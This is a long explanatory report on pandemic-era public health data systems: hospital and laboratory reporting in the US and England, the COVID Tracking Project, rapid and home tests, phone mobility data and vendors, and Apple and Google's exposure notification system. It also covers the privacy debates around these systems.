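Hospitals' duty to report lapsed at the end of April 2024, and reporting to NHSN became voluntary. HHS stopped updating *COVID-19 Reported Patient Impact and Hospital Capacity by Facility*, its public file of individual hospitals' figures, after 3 May. A lighter Medicare rule took effect on 1 November 2024, requiring hospitals to report weekly on beds and on patients with COVID-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). It also let HHS ask for more data in a public health emergency. HHS thus gained a standing legal requirement for hospitals to report,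 which it had lacked in March 2020, and a federal system to receive the data. Some states also use the data, including Wisconsin, whose Department of Health Services has drawn on NHSN reports for its hospital dashboard.

TeleTracking was replaceable because hospitals kept the original records and a public system could collect them again. Palantir proved harder to replace. An agency that wants to replace such a platform has to move hundreds of data feeds and retrain the people who use them, even if it owns all the data. In December 2022, the month hospitals returned to NHSN, CDC gave Palantir a five-year, $443 million contract to combine HHS Protect and several other Palantir-based systems. That is almost eighteen times what HHS committed to Palantir in April 2020, although the later contract covers much more work and a longer period.

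### England's COVID-19 Data Store

England started from a stronger position because most of its hospitals belong to the National Health Service (NHS), so the government did not have to persuade thousands of independent organisations to report. But it lacked a way to combine figures on beds, ventilators, staff absence and emergency calls. In March 2020 the NHS set up a COVID-19 Data Store with help from Palantir, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Faculty, a London AI company. The NHS kept control of the data, and the companies supplied the computing, software and analysts.

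Palantir charged £1 for its first few months of work. The UK government published the contract in June 2020, after the news site openDemocracy and the legal campaign group Foxglove threatened to sue for its release. In December 2020 Palantir won a two-year contract worth about £23 million, which allowed for uses beyond the pandemic. openDemocracy sued over the lack of public consultation, and the government agreed to consult the public before extending Palantir's work beyond COVID-19.

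In November 2023 NHS England chose a group led by Palantir to build a permanent successor, the Federated Data Platform, which connects information on waiting lists, operating theatres and discharges across hospitals. The contract is worth up to £330 million over seven years. Unlike the £1 deal, it followed an open competition, but Palantir entered with more than three years' experience of NHS data and had already built tools that officials used every day. A rival would have had to offer enough to justify switching. Earlier in 2023, before announcing the supplier, NHS England had also paid Palantir about £25 million to move existing work to the new platform.

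## Test results from commercial laboratories

No single organisation could count America's coronavirus tests, because clinics and drive-through sites took the swabs, laboratories analysed them, and each state collected the results under its own rules. Before the pandemic, CDC had never gathered comprehensive national testing data for any infectious disease, according to The Atlantic's *America's Entire Understanding of the Pandemic Was Shaped by Messy Data* (2021), a retrospective by two members of the COVID Tracking Project. For much of 2020, officials and journalists relied on the project's national count, which volunteers compiled by hand.

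CDC's first counts of COVID-19 tests covered only its own laboratories and those of state and local health departments. These laboratories did most of the early testing, but hospitals and companies such as Quest Diagnostics and LabCorp were soon doing most of it. By 11 May 2020 CDC's laboratories had tested 6,275 specimens and the public health laboratories 818,682, according to CDC's *Previous U.S. Viral Testing Data* (2020). The COVID Tracking Project's national total that day was about 8.99 million tests, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Number of COVID-19 tests performed by state*, so public laboratories had done roughly 9 per cent of the testing. The true share was probably lower, because some states counted people instead of tests and so understated the total. CDC then replaced its series with one that included commercial and hospital laboratories.

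### From the swab to the federal total

A COVID-19 test result could be delayed, lose information or go missing at each step between the test site and CDC. When a patient was tested at a drive-through site in April 2020, for example, a nurse took a swab, filled in an order form and sent both to a commercial laboratory. The laboratory reported the result to whoever had ordered the test and to the patient's state health department, which added it to the state's count and might pass it on to CDC.

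Delays often began in the laboratory, where swabs waited for machines and chemicals. On 26 March CDC extended its warning that public laboratories' recent counts were incomplete from the last four days to the last seven. That summer, outbreaks in the South and West stretched turnaround times to several days or even weeks, according to KFF Health News' *Testing Backlog Better, Giroir Says; Data System Worse, Health Officials Say*. Admiral Brett Giroir, who ran the Trump administration's testing strategy, said that backlogs were improving and that 56 per cent of results came back within three days. According to the COVID Tracking Project, results that take more than 48 hours come too late to isolate patients and trace their contacts properly.

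Many results then reached the state by fax, and somebody had to enter them by hand. Some states counted only the results that arrived electronically, while others added the faxes. A laboratory or county clearing a backlog could also send many old results at once, which looked like a sudden jump in testing.

The order form was another weak point, because a laboratory can report only the patient details that come with the sample. Laboratories had little practice in collecting race and ethnicity, and so many records lacked them that officials could not properly measure how much harder the epidemic was hitting Black, Latino and Indigenous communities. When a telephone number was missing, contact tracers could not call the patient. Many people got a test without seeing a doctor, so the state could not ask a doctor for the missing details. ACLA (2020), the trade association of the commercial laboratories,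 noted that the patient details required had varied from state to state. GAO recommended in 2020 that CDC determine whether it needed the authority to make states report race and ethnicity.

The federal government started to receive laboratory data only at the end of March, according to a summary of GAO's June 2020 findings by G2 Intelligence, a trade publication for laboratories. The data left out tests done on the spot in places such as doctors' offices. In May CDC published its first national total since February, 10,847,778 tests. Atlantic journalists compared CDC's figures with the states' own in an article published by Route Fifty as *State and Federal Data on COVID-19 Testing Don’t Match Up* (2020) and by Defense One as *The State and Federal Data on COVID-19 Testing Don’t Match Up* (2020). The national totals agreed, but many state totals did not. CDC's figure was too high for some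 states and too low for others, so the national totals probably agreed partly because errors cancelled out.

CDC counted every test while some states counted each person once, but the journalists found that this did not fully explain the differences. CDC had also been adding antibody tests, which look for a past infection, to viral tests, which look for a current one. The Hill's *Watchdog report finds delays, testing inaccuracies in government response to COVID-19* reports that GAO criticised this practice for inflating the number of tests.

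The federal government got some figures directly from laboratories. CDC said in August 2020 that for each state it used either the health department's electronic file or a combination of data from commercial, public health and hospital laboratories. HHS Protect, the platform that held the hospital data, also collected test data. But the main federal system, which CDC and the Association of Public Health Laboratories had started in April, depended on the states, and connecting them all took just over a year.

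### What missing negatives do to the positive rate

State reporting laws exist mainly to find infected people so that health departments can isolate them and trace their contacts. Every state therefore required laboratories to report positive results, but many had not required them to report negative results, which give departments nothing to investigate. In the pandemic, officials also needed negative results to tell whether a low number of cases meant little infection or little testing.

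The usual way to judge this is the positive rate, or test positivity, which is the share of tests that come back positive. If P is the number of positives, N the number of negatives and r the share of negatives that reach the state, then:

apparent positive rate = P ÷ (P + rN)

Suppose laboratories test 1,000 people, of whom 100 are positive, and report every positive result but only some of the negatives.

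| Share of negatives reported | Results the state receives | Apparent positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 10.0% |
| 75% | 775 | 12.9% |
| 50% | 550 | 18.2% |
| 25% | 325 | 30.8% |
| None | 100 | 100% |

A change in reporting can also look like a change in the epidemic. If laboratories that reported only half of their negative results start reporting all of them, the positivity rate falls from 18.2 to 10 per cent, although nobody's chance of infection has changed. States based travel restrictions and reopening decisions on this rate, and The Atlantic's retrospective criticises officials for treating it as far more precise and comparable than it was.

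The choice of what to count could matter as much as missing results. One state's record at The COVID Tracking Project shows 806,351 people tested by 7 March 2021 but 3,123,348 "test encounters", which count a person once for each day they were tested. The state had 153,260 positive specimens. The positive rate is 4.9 per cent if this number is divided by encounters and 19 per cent if it is divided by people. The second calculation mixes specimens with people, but someone working quickly from a state's website could easily make it.

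### The COVID Tracking Project

The project began on 7 March 2020, when two Atlantic journalists teamed up with a researcher who was also compiling test figures. The founders expected to work for "a couple of weeks at most" before the federal government made them unnecessary, according to Campus Technology's *Johns Hopkins Now Compiling U.S. COVID Testing Data* (2021). More than 400 people contributed over the following year. Columbia Journalism Review quotes one founder, Alexis Madrigal, estimating that the work took tens of thousands of hours.

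Volunteers spent about three hours every afternoon visiting the websites of 56 states and territories, copying the totals into a shared dataset and noting anything unusual. Some numbers were in PDFs or were given only in live broadcasts of press conferences, and states kept changing their pages and definitions, so the project relied more on people than on automated tools. It had no access to laboratories' records and published only data that was already public, so a federal agency could have done the same work.

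The COVID Tracking Project explained the faults in its method on its website. It dated each figure by the day a volunteer collected it, so counts dipped at weekends and jumped later in the week. More seriously, it had at first calculated many states' total tests by adding the people who had tested positive to those who had tested negative, so a nursing home worker with ten negative tests would usually count once. On 17 September 2020 the project switched four states to counts that included repeat tests, which raised the national total by 2,136,206 and the number of new tests for that day by about 8 per cent. Because the states' definitions still differed, the project refused to publish positive rates and advised governments not to rely on them when changing policy.

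Federal bodies used the COVID Tracking Project's figures. In April 2020 the White House put one of The Atlantic's charts on its website, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The COVID Tracking Project's *Our Analysis* claims that two presidential administrations used the project's data, along with CDC, HHS and the Food and Drug Administration. It also counts at least 11 letters in which members of Congress cited the data when they demanded answers from government leaders and commercial laboratories. The claims in *Our Analysis* are the project's account of its own influence, but the chart shows that at least the White House found the data worth using.

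The project stopped collecting data on 7 March 2021, exactly a year after it began. In an NPR interview carried by KRWG, *Why A Major COVID-19 Tracking Project Is Shutting Down* (2021), Madrigal said that compiling national statistics was properly the federal government's job. According to Axios' *Popular independent COVID tracker officially ends daily updates* (2021), the founders cited the hospital data from HHS, CDC's vaccine tracker and CDC's county-level test data as signs that the government was now publishing enough.

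A May 2021 retrospective in The Atlantic found that federal hospital figures had become very reliable, but that federal test figures for many states had persistent problems. Johns Hopkins, a private university, took over compiling state test data, so researchers still had a count from outside the government.

### Section 18115 of the CARES Act

Section 18115 of the CARES Act, which became law on 27 March 2020, required every laboratory that performed or analysed a COVID-19 test to report the result to HHS, and it let the department decide how and when. HHS's *COVID-19 Pandemic Response, Laboratory Data Reporting* (2020), issued on 4 June, required laboratories to report every result, positive or negative, within 24 hours and gave them until 1 August to supply all the required fields. HHS released technical specifications only on the Friday before that deadline, according to the American Hospital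 Association's *HHS releases COVID-19 laboratory data reporting specifications* (2020).

HHS told laboratories to report results to the health department where the patient lived, so that local officials could start investigating at once. The state would then send CDC a daily file without names. A laboratory could also use a shared platform, such as the one run by the Association of Public Health Laboratories, which would forward the full record to the state and a version without identifying details to CDC.

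| Who received it | Information required or requested |
|---|---|
| States and CDC | 18 fields, including the type of test, its result and dates, the laboratory, and the patient's age, sex, race, ethnicity, ZIP code and county |
| States only | the patient's name, street address, telephone number and date of birth, and the ordering provider's address and telephone number |
| Asked when ordering the test | seven questions, such as whether the patient had symptoms, worked in healthcare or lived in a nursing home |

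The requirement to report negative results corrected the fault in the positive rate, at least in principle, but other problems remained. The 24-hour reporting deadline ran from when the laboratory knew the result, so a swab could wait a week for analysis without anyone breaking the rule. HHS asked those who ordered or performed tests to make "every reasonable effort" to collect demographic details, but a laboratory could not report a patient's race if the clinic had left that field blank. HHS collected the data through the states' existing channels, which was faster than building a new system but preserved the differences between states.

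The guidance set no penalty for failing to report. The September 2020 Medicare rule that bound hospitals also allowed fines for laboratories, but it was hardest to enforce where testing was expanding most quickly. Good Morning America reported that doctors' offices were required to report rapid test results but often failed to do so or did so inconsistently. Blythe Adamson, an epidemiologist who had served on the White House task force, told the programme that the main problem was the lack of good infrastructure for collecting data centrally. If so, fines alone would have done little to improve reporting.

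Ten months after Congress passed the law, GAO found that incomplete and inconsistent test data from the states had made it harder to get resources to the areas and people that most needed them, according to Axios' *Federal watchdog finds lack of data, resources impede COVID response* (2021). HHS also assessed the quality of its own COVID-19 statistics. It rated death certificate data the best and testing data the worst, because the testing data left out some care settings and gave too little detail about patients.

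The federal duty to report test results applied only during the declared public health emergency, so it ended on 11 May 2023. Laboratories still had to follow state laws, but HHS could no longer use section 18115 to make them report every negative result. CDC instead used data from a voluntary network of laboratories to estimate the national share of tests that were positive. These data could show whether infections were rising, but they did not include every test.

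### Rapid tests and home tests

The laboratory channels had been built for PCR tests, which detect the virus's genetic material and usually need a laboratory. Starting in the summer of 2020, nursing homes, schools and doctors' offices used antigen tests, which detect the virus's proteins. Some gave a result in 15 minutes and cost as little as $5. The person doing the test was often a nurse or school employee with no electronic link to the health department.

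In October 2020 the COVID Tracking Project compared the states' counts of antigen tests with those of a manufacturer, Quidel, which had shared its figures with Carnegie Mellon University. Between 26 May and 9 October, Quidel counted more than 3 million of its own tests used in the United States, while the states reported fewer than half a million antigen tests of all brands. In Texas, Quidel counted 932,000 of its tests and the state reported 143,000 of all brands, so at least 85 per cent were missing from the state's count. The real gap was probably wider, because five other antigen tests had federal authorisation.

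Part of the national difference came from what states chose to publish. Only 12 of the 56 states and territories gave separate antigen totals, nine combined them with other test results, 19 published only PCR tests and 16 were unclear. Texas was one of the 12, so this cannot explain its figures.

Positive results were also missing. By 5 October Texas had reported 12,700 positive antigen tests statewide. But 15 of its 254 counties had reported 28,300 probable cases, most of them identified by antigen tests, so more than 14,000 people in those counties alone must have had a positive antigen test. Unreported results could therefore hide cases, as well as inflate the positive rate as they did in the earlier example.

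Adding antigen tests to a state's total could also lower its positive rate without any drop in infection. Schools and employers often used these tests to screen people with no symptoms, few of whom were infected, while PCR tests went more often to people whom a doctor suspected of having the virus.

Section 18115 required laboratories to report results, but the duty did not extend to people testing themselves at home. In June 2020, before regulators had authorised any test that people could complete entirely at home, HHS "encouraged" developers to think about ways of reporting results, such as a smartphone app. When home tests became common, most users had no obligation to tell anyone the result and little reason to do so. The manufacturer might know how many kits it had sold, but not how many people had used them or what the results were.

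Home tests also distorted the figures that laboratories continued to send. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who test themselves, 100 are positive. If 50 of those go to a clinic to confirm the result and everyone else stays home, the laboratory receives 50 tests, nearly all of them positive. Even if the laboratory reports every test, the state misses half the cases and nearly all the negatives. Stricter enforcement against laboratories would not have recovered the missing results.

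### The shortage of tests

Complete reporting would not have produced more swabs, chemicals or laboratory capacity. On 13 March 2020 a medical adviser at the Department of Veterans Affairs wrote to other federal officials that the country had been "flying blind for weeks with essentially no [testing]". The Union of Concerned Scientists quotes his email to show that officials lacked data, but most of the missing information at that point did not exist in any laboratory's files because nobody had tested the patients.

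When tests are scarce, doctors keep them for the sickest people. Even a perfect record of the results would then show few cases and a high positive rate, and nobody could tell from it with certainty how many of the people turned away were infected. Estimating that number requires other evidence, such as a survey that tests a random sample of the population.

Better data could have helped officials see which laboratories were falling behind and decide where to send scarce supplies, which was one of the uses HHS had in mind when it wrote its guidance. But a patient who waited eight days for a result had probably spent much of that time in contact with other people. Faster reporting from the laboratory to the state would have shortened that delay by a day or two at most, and the rest depended on how quickly the laboratory could run the test.

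## Location and contact data from phones

Test results showed officials where the virus had spread, but not whether people were obeying orders to stay at home. Google, Facebook, phone operators and the makers of many smaller apps could tell within days, because they already recorded where their customers' phones went. In the spring of 2020 they began to give or sell governments mobility data, which are measures of how people move, derived from these records. Apple and Google also built a system for warning people who had been near someone infected, and they set the terms on which governments could use it.

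### Where mobility data come from

Some platforms keep location histories. Google's figures came from people who had turned on Location History, which is off by default, so they covered only a sample of its users. A platform of that size can publish figures for most of the world at once, but they leave out anyone without a smartphone, and outsiders see only the totals the platform chooses to release.

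Data brokers collect location readings from other companies' apps. The readings are precise enough for a broker such as SafeGraph to count visits to a particular shop or pharmacy. But they come only from people who use certain apps, who may differ from the rest of the population in age, income or religion. A broker may also lose part of its sample when an app maker or the developer of a phone's operating system changes its rules.

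The call logs that phone operators keep for billing include people with basic phones, which matters most in poor countries. Among the poorest fifth of Africans, 55 per cent have access to a mobile phone but fewer than 7 per cent have mobile internet. The locations they give are much less exact, because a rural cell tower may serve a wide area and operators log a location only when somebody uses the phone. Families share phones, some people switch between SIM cards, and one operator's customers may be richer or more urban than another's.

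None of these sources shows whether people came close enough to infect each other. Someone who drives 20 miles alone to a forest travels further than someone who walks to a crowded wedding, but is less likely to catch or spread the virus. *The Use of Human Mobility Data in Public Health Emergencies* (Balsari, Buckee and colleagues, 2022), a white paper from a series of Harvard seminars, reports that movement and infections were closely related during the first lockdowns, when nearly everyone stopped travelling at once. The relationship weakened as restrictions began to vary by place.

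### Working out a change from baseline

Google published only percentage changes, not the number of visits. *Google COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports* (Aktay, Bavadekar and colleagues, 2020) describes the method. Google compared each day with a baseline, which was the median for the same day of the week over the five weeks from 3 January to 6 February 2020.

Suppose a county's transit stations had 980, 1,040, 1,000, 1,150 and 1,010 visitors on the five Fridays in that period. The median is 1,010, so one unusually busy Friday makes little difference. If 404 people visited on Friday 20 March, then:

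change = (404 ÷ 1,010) − 1 = −60 per cent

Before this calculation, Google added random noise to every count, a technique called differential privacy. It limits how much anyone can learn about one person by comparing the results with and without that person's data. For a single county count, Google set the privacy parameter ε at 0.22, so adding or removing one person's data for a day could change the probability of any given result by a factor of at most e^0.22, or about 1.25. For all the place visits one person could contribute in a day combined, the limit was e^1.76, or about 5.8. The noise in a county count had a standard deviation of 6.4 people, which is less than one percentage point in the example.

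The noise mattered more in small places. Google left out any figure based on fewer than 100 people, and any with a 5 per cent or greater chance of being wrong by more than 10 percentage points. If visits in a small county fell from 200 a day to 80, the county would have no figure for the days when the fall was largest.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the result. Apple counted requests for directions in its Maps app and compared every day with Monday 13 January 2020. If a city had 10,000 requests that Monday, 15,000 on a normal Saturday and 9,000 on a Saturday during lockdown, Apple's index would show a fall of 10 per cent for that Saturday, although requests were 40 per cent below those of a normal Saturday. Google used a separate baseline for each day of the week, which avoids this error but not the effect of the seasons. Google warned in *Calibrate your region*, a checklist for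 users, that a cold January could bias the comparison. Visits to parks in a northern country would normally rise by May, with or without a lockdown.

### What four providers offered

Google and Apple made their figures public. Facebook shared more detailed data with approved researchers through the COVID-19 Mobility Data Network, a group of more than 150 academics who passed their analyses to public officials. The CDC bought SafeGraph's data.

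| | Google | Apple | Facebook, through the network | SafeGraph, bought by CDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | Daily visits to six kinds of place, down to US counties | Daily requests for driving, walking and transit directions, by city or region | Movement between map tiles | Visits to businesses and neighbourhoods, some of them hourly |
| Price | Free | Free | Free | $420,000 for one year |
| Privacy method | Added noise and minimum counts | No link to an Apple ID and no stored location history | Aggregation by tile, without names | Aggregated counts, without names |
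| Permitted use | Anything within Google's terms of service | Open to governments and the public | Research and aid work; no passing on the raw data | CDC listed uses beyond COVID-19 |
| How it ended | Google stopped updates on 15 October 2022 | Apple stopped updates on 14 April 2022 | Meta planned to reduce the detail by 31 May 2022 | The purchase covered one year |

Google first published its mobility reports on 2 April 2020, and the data usually lagged by only two or three days. In its *Mobility Report CSV Documentation*, Google advised against comparing countries with each other, or cities with rural areas, because location accuracy varied. *Examining COVID-19 Forecasting using Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (2020) used a separate, more revealing Google data set of flows between places, which was available only with the company's permission.

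When Apple launched its reports on 14 April 2020, it presented them as a possible "foundation for new public policies" (Apple, 2020). It stopped updating them exactly two years later. Evans (2022), in *2 years later, Apple has closed its useful COVID-19 service*, wrote that Apple had made no announcement and that nobody seemed to have noticed. If he was right, few officials still relied on the reports by then. Google did announce the end of its own reports, which remain online as a historical record (Google, *Community Mobility Reports*, 2022).

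A new supplier could compare movement with January 2020, the old series' starting point, only if it had been keeping records then. Finazzi (2022), in *Replacing discontinued Big Tech mobility reports*, tried to work out how many users a new data set would need to match Apple's and Google's.

Facebook's data deteriorated partly because of decisions by other companies. Balsari and colleagues explain that phone operating systems had begun asking users almost weekly whether they still wanted to share their location, and many said no. Meta (formerly Facebook) planned to switch to another source with more users but less detail. Its tiles would be no smaller than 2.4 kilometres, and it would update at most once a day. The change affected about ten of the programme's 35 data sets, mostly those responders used in a crisis.

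SafeGraph, too, gave its data away at first. By late March 2020 it was working with more than 80 academic groups, agencies and task forces, according to the NYU Center for Data Science. A SafeGraph employee later told Federal News Network that its consortium had grown to about 1,000 organisations. A year into the pandemic, CDC paid for access without competition, under an emergency justification. The award notice, republished by SAM Daily (2021), a site that lists federal contracts, is dated 16 April 2021, two days before that justification expired.

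Documents obtained by Motherboard, a technology news site, show that CDC valued the data for monitoring curfew zones hour by hour and counting visits to pharmacies that gave vaccines. CDC also wanted to study visits to schools and the effects of policy on the Navajo Nation. The Week's *The CDC reportedly monitored the location data of millions of phones* repeats Motherboard's conclusion that CDC had used COVID-19 to speed up a purchase it wanted for broader purposes. In May 2022, a senator asked CDC to explain the purchase, according to *Sen. Johnson Asks CDC Why It Bought Location Data* (2022), a notice from the privacy group EPIC. EPIC adds that Google had banned the vendor, SafeGraph, from its app store, so a vendor could itself depend on a platform.

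CDC found other vendors. In a June 2021 notice (SAM Daily, 2021), it announced that it would buy 12 months of data from Cuebiq because its COVID-19 work would otherwise be "detrimentally affected". It expected to open any later purchases to competition, and in July 2023 it published a tender, *Aggregated Mobility Data to Support CDC/ATSDR Public Health Priorities* (2023). Five companies bid. GovForum's *CDC awards $5M CDC/ATSDR Aggregated Mobility Data Support contract* (2023) reports that CarbonReach won with a bid of $4.55 million over five years, or about $910,000 a year. CDC could therefore replace a vendor more easily than it could have replaced Google. But each vendor has its own mix of apps, so switching vendors can shift the data in ways that look like changes in people's behaviour.

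### How officials used the figures

CrisisReady, a group based at Harvard and the aid organisation Direct Relief, asked people in the Facebook network how they had used the data. In *Understanding the Use of Mobility Data in Disasters*, Chan, Tsay and colleagues analysed 33 of these interviews, held with 45 researchers and officials from June to September 2020. Most interviewees wanted to know where people were moving and whether they were staying at home. One team ranked a city's neighbourhoods by how much commuting had continued, to find where essential workers lived. A county emergency office used the data in an early warning system that helped it decide where to send protective equipment and offer tests.

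Few interviewees could name a policy that the data had changed. One researcher had used phone operators' records to model what would happen if people travelled freely over the Eid holidays. The government extended its lockdown, but the researcher would not claim that the model was the reason. Others sent weekly reports to a health department without knowing what happened to them. The interviewees had all chosen to work with mobility data, so officials in general probably used such data even less.

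A clearer case comes from Tennessee, where Governor Bill Lee cited data from Unacast, another vendor, along with traffic counts, when he ordered people to stay at home on 2 April 2020. Keith Britt, an analyst at a hospital in Knoxville, told CrisisReady that the governor had locked down the state after seeing a small rise in movement in Unacast's figures. Britt then asked Unacast for the same data, and the company quoted him $1,000 a week. The hospital would not pay $52,000 a year, so he used free figures from Google and SafeGraph.

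Britt had already given up on Facebook's data because they lacked a pre-pandemic baseline. CrisisReady's *Mobility Data Beyond Facebook & Data Seeking Behaviors* explains that Facebook started collecting data for a region only when a team there joined the programme. Collection for British Columbia began in May 2020. If movement was then at half its normal level, a full return to normal would appear as a rise of 100 per cent. Cities that joined at different times could not compare their results.

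New Orleans wanted to aim the mayor's messages at particular neighbourhoods, but many of Facebook's map tiles for the city contained too few users. The city switched to census-tract figures from another supplier, Camber, and used SafeGraph's counts of visits to plan business reopenings. The governor of Massachusetts, by contrast, told an analyst to use Facebook's data because Apple's were not detailed enough.

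Teams that gained access to the data did not immediately understand it. One team in Thailand spent five or six days working out what Facebook's data represented, and had to ask the company repeatedly. Interviewees who thought they had succeeded often credited one person who could explain the data to officials and change the analysis when the officials' questions changed. CrisisReady (2021) calls this person a data translator. Academics mostly did this work unpaid, and universities seldom reward it, so few could continue for long.

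### Forecasts and the people missing from them

Early studies suggested that mobility data would be very useful for forecasting. Badr, Du and colleagues (2020) compared movement between and within 25 of the worst-hit American counties with the growth of cases. The correlation was above 0.7 in 20 of them, and a fall in movement took about 9 to 12 days to show up in the case numbers, which would have given officials more than a week's warning. But people also began to wash their hands, avoid crowds and work from home during those weeks, so the study could not isolate the effect of travel.

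More elaborate models gained less. The forecasting model that used Google's restricted data had 6 per cent less error than its best rival, on a measure that gives less weight to errors in the largest counties. Its method also differed from its rivals', so the mobility data may not account for all of the gain. Chan and colleagues cite a review of 136 modelling papers, of which only one in four evaluated how well the models had performed. More than half made national predictions, although the officials who might have used them were mostly making local decisions.

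Mobility data also miss some people more than others. Coston, Guha and colleagues (2021) tested this by comparing SafeGraph's counts of visits to North Carolina polling places with official records of who voted there in 2018. SafeGraph's data included a smaller share of voters at polling places with more older and non-white voters. A health department that sent masks or test kits where the data showed the most activity would therefore have sent too few to some of the people at greatest risk from the virus.

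Accurate mobility data can also be misinterpreted. Low-income neighbourhoods often showed more movement during lockdown because residents could not work from home. Balsari and colleagues report that police in many places treated this as evidence of disobedience, sometimes with brutal results. In one large East Coast city, health officials asked the network's researchers not to share mobility data with the police.

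### Asking phone operators in 41 countries

Mobile operators' records were the best option for much of Africa, but getting them required separate negotiations in each country. The World Bank considered 41 countries, 28 of them in Africa, and dropped four as too sensitive. Within seven months, operators in 16 countries had agreed to share aggregated data, but only five of those countries' governments had also given the necessary approvals. That number rose to nine within a year.

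Government approval was the main obstacle in almost half of the countries where the Bank pursued access. Of the seven countries that had an operator's consent but no working project, three were holding presidential elections, when even aggregated data on people's movements were politically sensitive. Talks were continuing in three others, and in the seventh the data cost too much. In nearly a fifth of attempts, the Bank and the operator could not agree on a contract. Some operators were offering the data for free and did not want to pay lawyers to review a long agreement. Others already had an exclusive arrangement with another organisation.

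Preparation made the most difference. The Bank's first success was in a country where an operator had already shared data during a cholera outbreak, so the contract, the permissions and some trust were in place. Researchers wrote a program that the operator ran on its own computers, and the operator shared only totals. The Bank then removed any figure based on 15 or fewer SIM cards. In another country, the telecoms regulator already received data from every operator for a transport project and agreed to let the Bank use them for COVID-19. Having data from every operator also avoided the bias of relying on a single company's customers.

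Four of the nine successes came through the headquarters of multinational operators. One agreement with Vodafone made access possible in four countries, but not all of them went ahead, because each still needed its own government's permission. A local operator could sign much sooner, but for only one country. The data went into dashboards and, in one case, into a model of how the virus might spread between districts. The government's COVID-19 research group considered that model alongside other evidence. But in most of the 41 countries, the first lockdown ended before anyone could have used the data to manage it.

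The European Commission had more bargaining power and was more successful. In March 2020 it asked the large European mobile operators for aggregated data, and they agreed to share it voluntarily. By the following year, 17 operators were supplying data covering 22 member states and Norway. The Commission's Joint Research Centre used the data to map travel between areas and estimate how far lockdowns had reduced movement. *On the Use of Data from Multiple Mobile Network Operators in Europe* (Vespe, Iacus and colleagues, 2021) describes the work from the Commission's side.

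Each operator defined a movement in its own way and used its own map areas, so the Centre could compare trends between countries more reliably than levels. It could ask the companies to standardise their data but could not require it. The EU has since adopted the Data Act, which lets public bodies demand some data in an emergency. South Korea could already compel operators to hand over the location records of infected people.

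### How exposure notification works

Apple and Google announced their exposure notification system on 10 April 2020 and released it on 20 May. It used Bluetooth, the short-range radio that connects phones to headphones, to detect which phones had been near each other, but did not record where they had been. Only a public health authority, or a developer working for one, could build an app on the system, and each country was normally limited to one app. The app could not ask for the phone's location, and users had to agree before it shared anything.

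The system works in five steps:

1. Each day a phone creates a random key and uses it to generate a series of identifiers. It broadcasts one at a time, changing it every 10 to 20 minutes so that nobody can follow the phone.
2. Nearby phones store the identifiers they receive, with the time and the strength of the signal, for 14 days.
3. If a user tests positive, the health authority supplies a code to confirm it. With the user's consent, the phone then uploads its daily keys for up to 14 days.
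4. Every other phone regularly downloads the new keys, recreates the identifiers from them and looks for matches among those it has stored.
5. If there is a match, the phone estimates the risk from the signal's strength and duration, using settings chosen by the health authority. Above a certain score, it warns its owner.

Each key produces 144 identifiers, one for every ten minutes of the day. If 1,000 people upload 14 keys each, every phone has to check about two million identifiers, which takes a modern phone little time. The authority's server receives the keys of people who tested positive but no record of whom they met, because each user's phone does the matching. Signal strength is a rough guide to distance, because a body or a bag weakens the signal, while a thin wall may let it through and link neighbours who never met.

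### Britain changes course and France does not

Britain had planned to match contacts centrally. Under the design by NHSX, the NHS's technology unit, a user with symptoms would upload a list of the phones they had been near, and a government server would select whom to warn. Epidemiologists could then study how the virus spread and adjust the warnings. NHSX began a trial on the Isle of Wight in early May 2020.

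The NHS contact-tracing app worked poorly on iPhones. Apple normally stops an app from broadcasting freely over Bluetooth when it is not open on the screen, to save power and prevent tracking, and it lifted this limit only for apps that used the system it had built with Google. In tests, the NHS app detected 75 per cent of nearby Android phones but only 4 per cent of iPhones. Apple and Google's system detected 99 per cent of both, though it was worse at judging distance. On 18 June the government dropped its own design and switched to theirs. The new app came out in England and Wales 14 weeks later, on 24 September, as a second wave of infections was growing.

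Germany gave up its plans for central matching in April, but France kept its own. Apple refused France's request to relax the Bluetooth limit, but the government still launched its StopCovid app on 2 June. Three weeks later, about 1.9 million people had downloaded it, but only 68 had reported a positive test through it and 14 others had received a warning. The government relaunched the app in October as TousAntiCovid. Many more people installed this version, especially after it began to store the vaccination certificates they needed to enter restaurants.

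StopCovid's results alone do not show that central matching fails, because France had few infections in June and hardly anyone had the app. If a share p of the population uses an app, and users meet one another no more often than chance, the app can detect p² of all encounters. That is about 0.1 per cent of encounters when 3 per cent of people use the app, and nearly 8 per cent when 28 per cent do.

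### Infections averted

About 28 per cent of people in England and Wales (16.5 million) regularly used the NHS COVID-19 app in its first three months. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) used two methods to estimate how many infections the app prevented up to the end of December 2020.

One method started from the 1.7 million warnings the app sent. About 6 per cent of those warned, or roughly 100,000 people, later tested positive, a rate close to that among contacts found by human tracers. The researchers then modelled how many others these people would have infected if nobody had warned them, and how many those would have infected in turn. They estimated that the warnings averted 284,000 cases, with a range of 108,000 to 450,000 depending on the assumptions. The most uncertain assumption was how many people stayed at home after a warning,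 since the app did not check.

The other method compared similar neighbouring areas with different levels of app use. Areas with more users had fewer cases, which implied that the app had averted 594,000 cases. But people who install a health app may also be more careful in other ways, and the researchers could only partly adjust for this, so the lower estimate is safer. Some of the team had advised the NHS on the app, so they were not entirely independent. A later study by much the same group estimated that the app averted about one million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year.

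Balsari and colleagues concluded in 2022 that almost all digital contact tracing had not demonstrably improved public health. The British results are an exception, and they depended on conditions that many countries lacked. Millions of people used the app, tests were widely available, and positive results reached the app quickly enough for warnings to be useful.

### Whether the companies' terms were too strict

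The privacy argument for the terms is that a government with a central record of who met whom may use it for other purposes. For example, users of Singapore's contact tracing app, TraceTogether, learned in January 2021 that the police could obtain its data for criminal investigations. Balsari and colleagues describe public outrage and a loss of trust. Distrust also leads to deaths if it keeps people from installing a contact tracing app. Civil rights groups in Massachusetts warned that racial minorities and immigrants, who were among those most at risk from the virus, were the least likely to take part.

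Defenders of central matching replied that a legislature could forbid such uses, and that voters can remove a government but not the management of Apple or Google. Singapore did pass a law limiting police use of the data, but only after the outrage, and it still allowed access for serious crimes. A technical limit protects people from the start, and a later government cannot repeal it.

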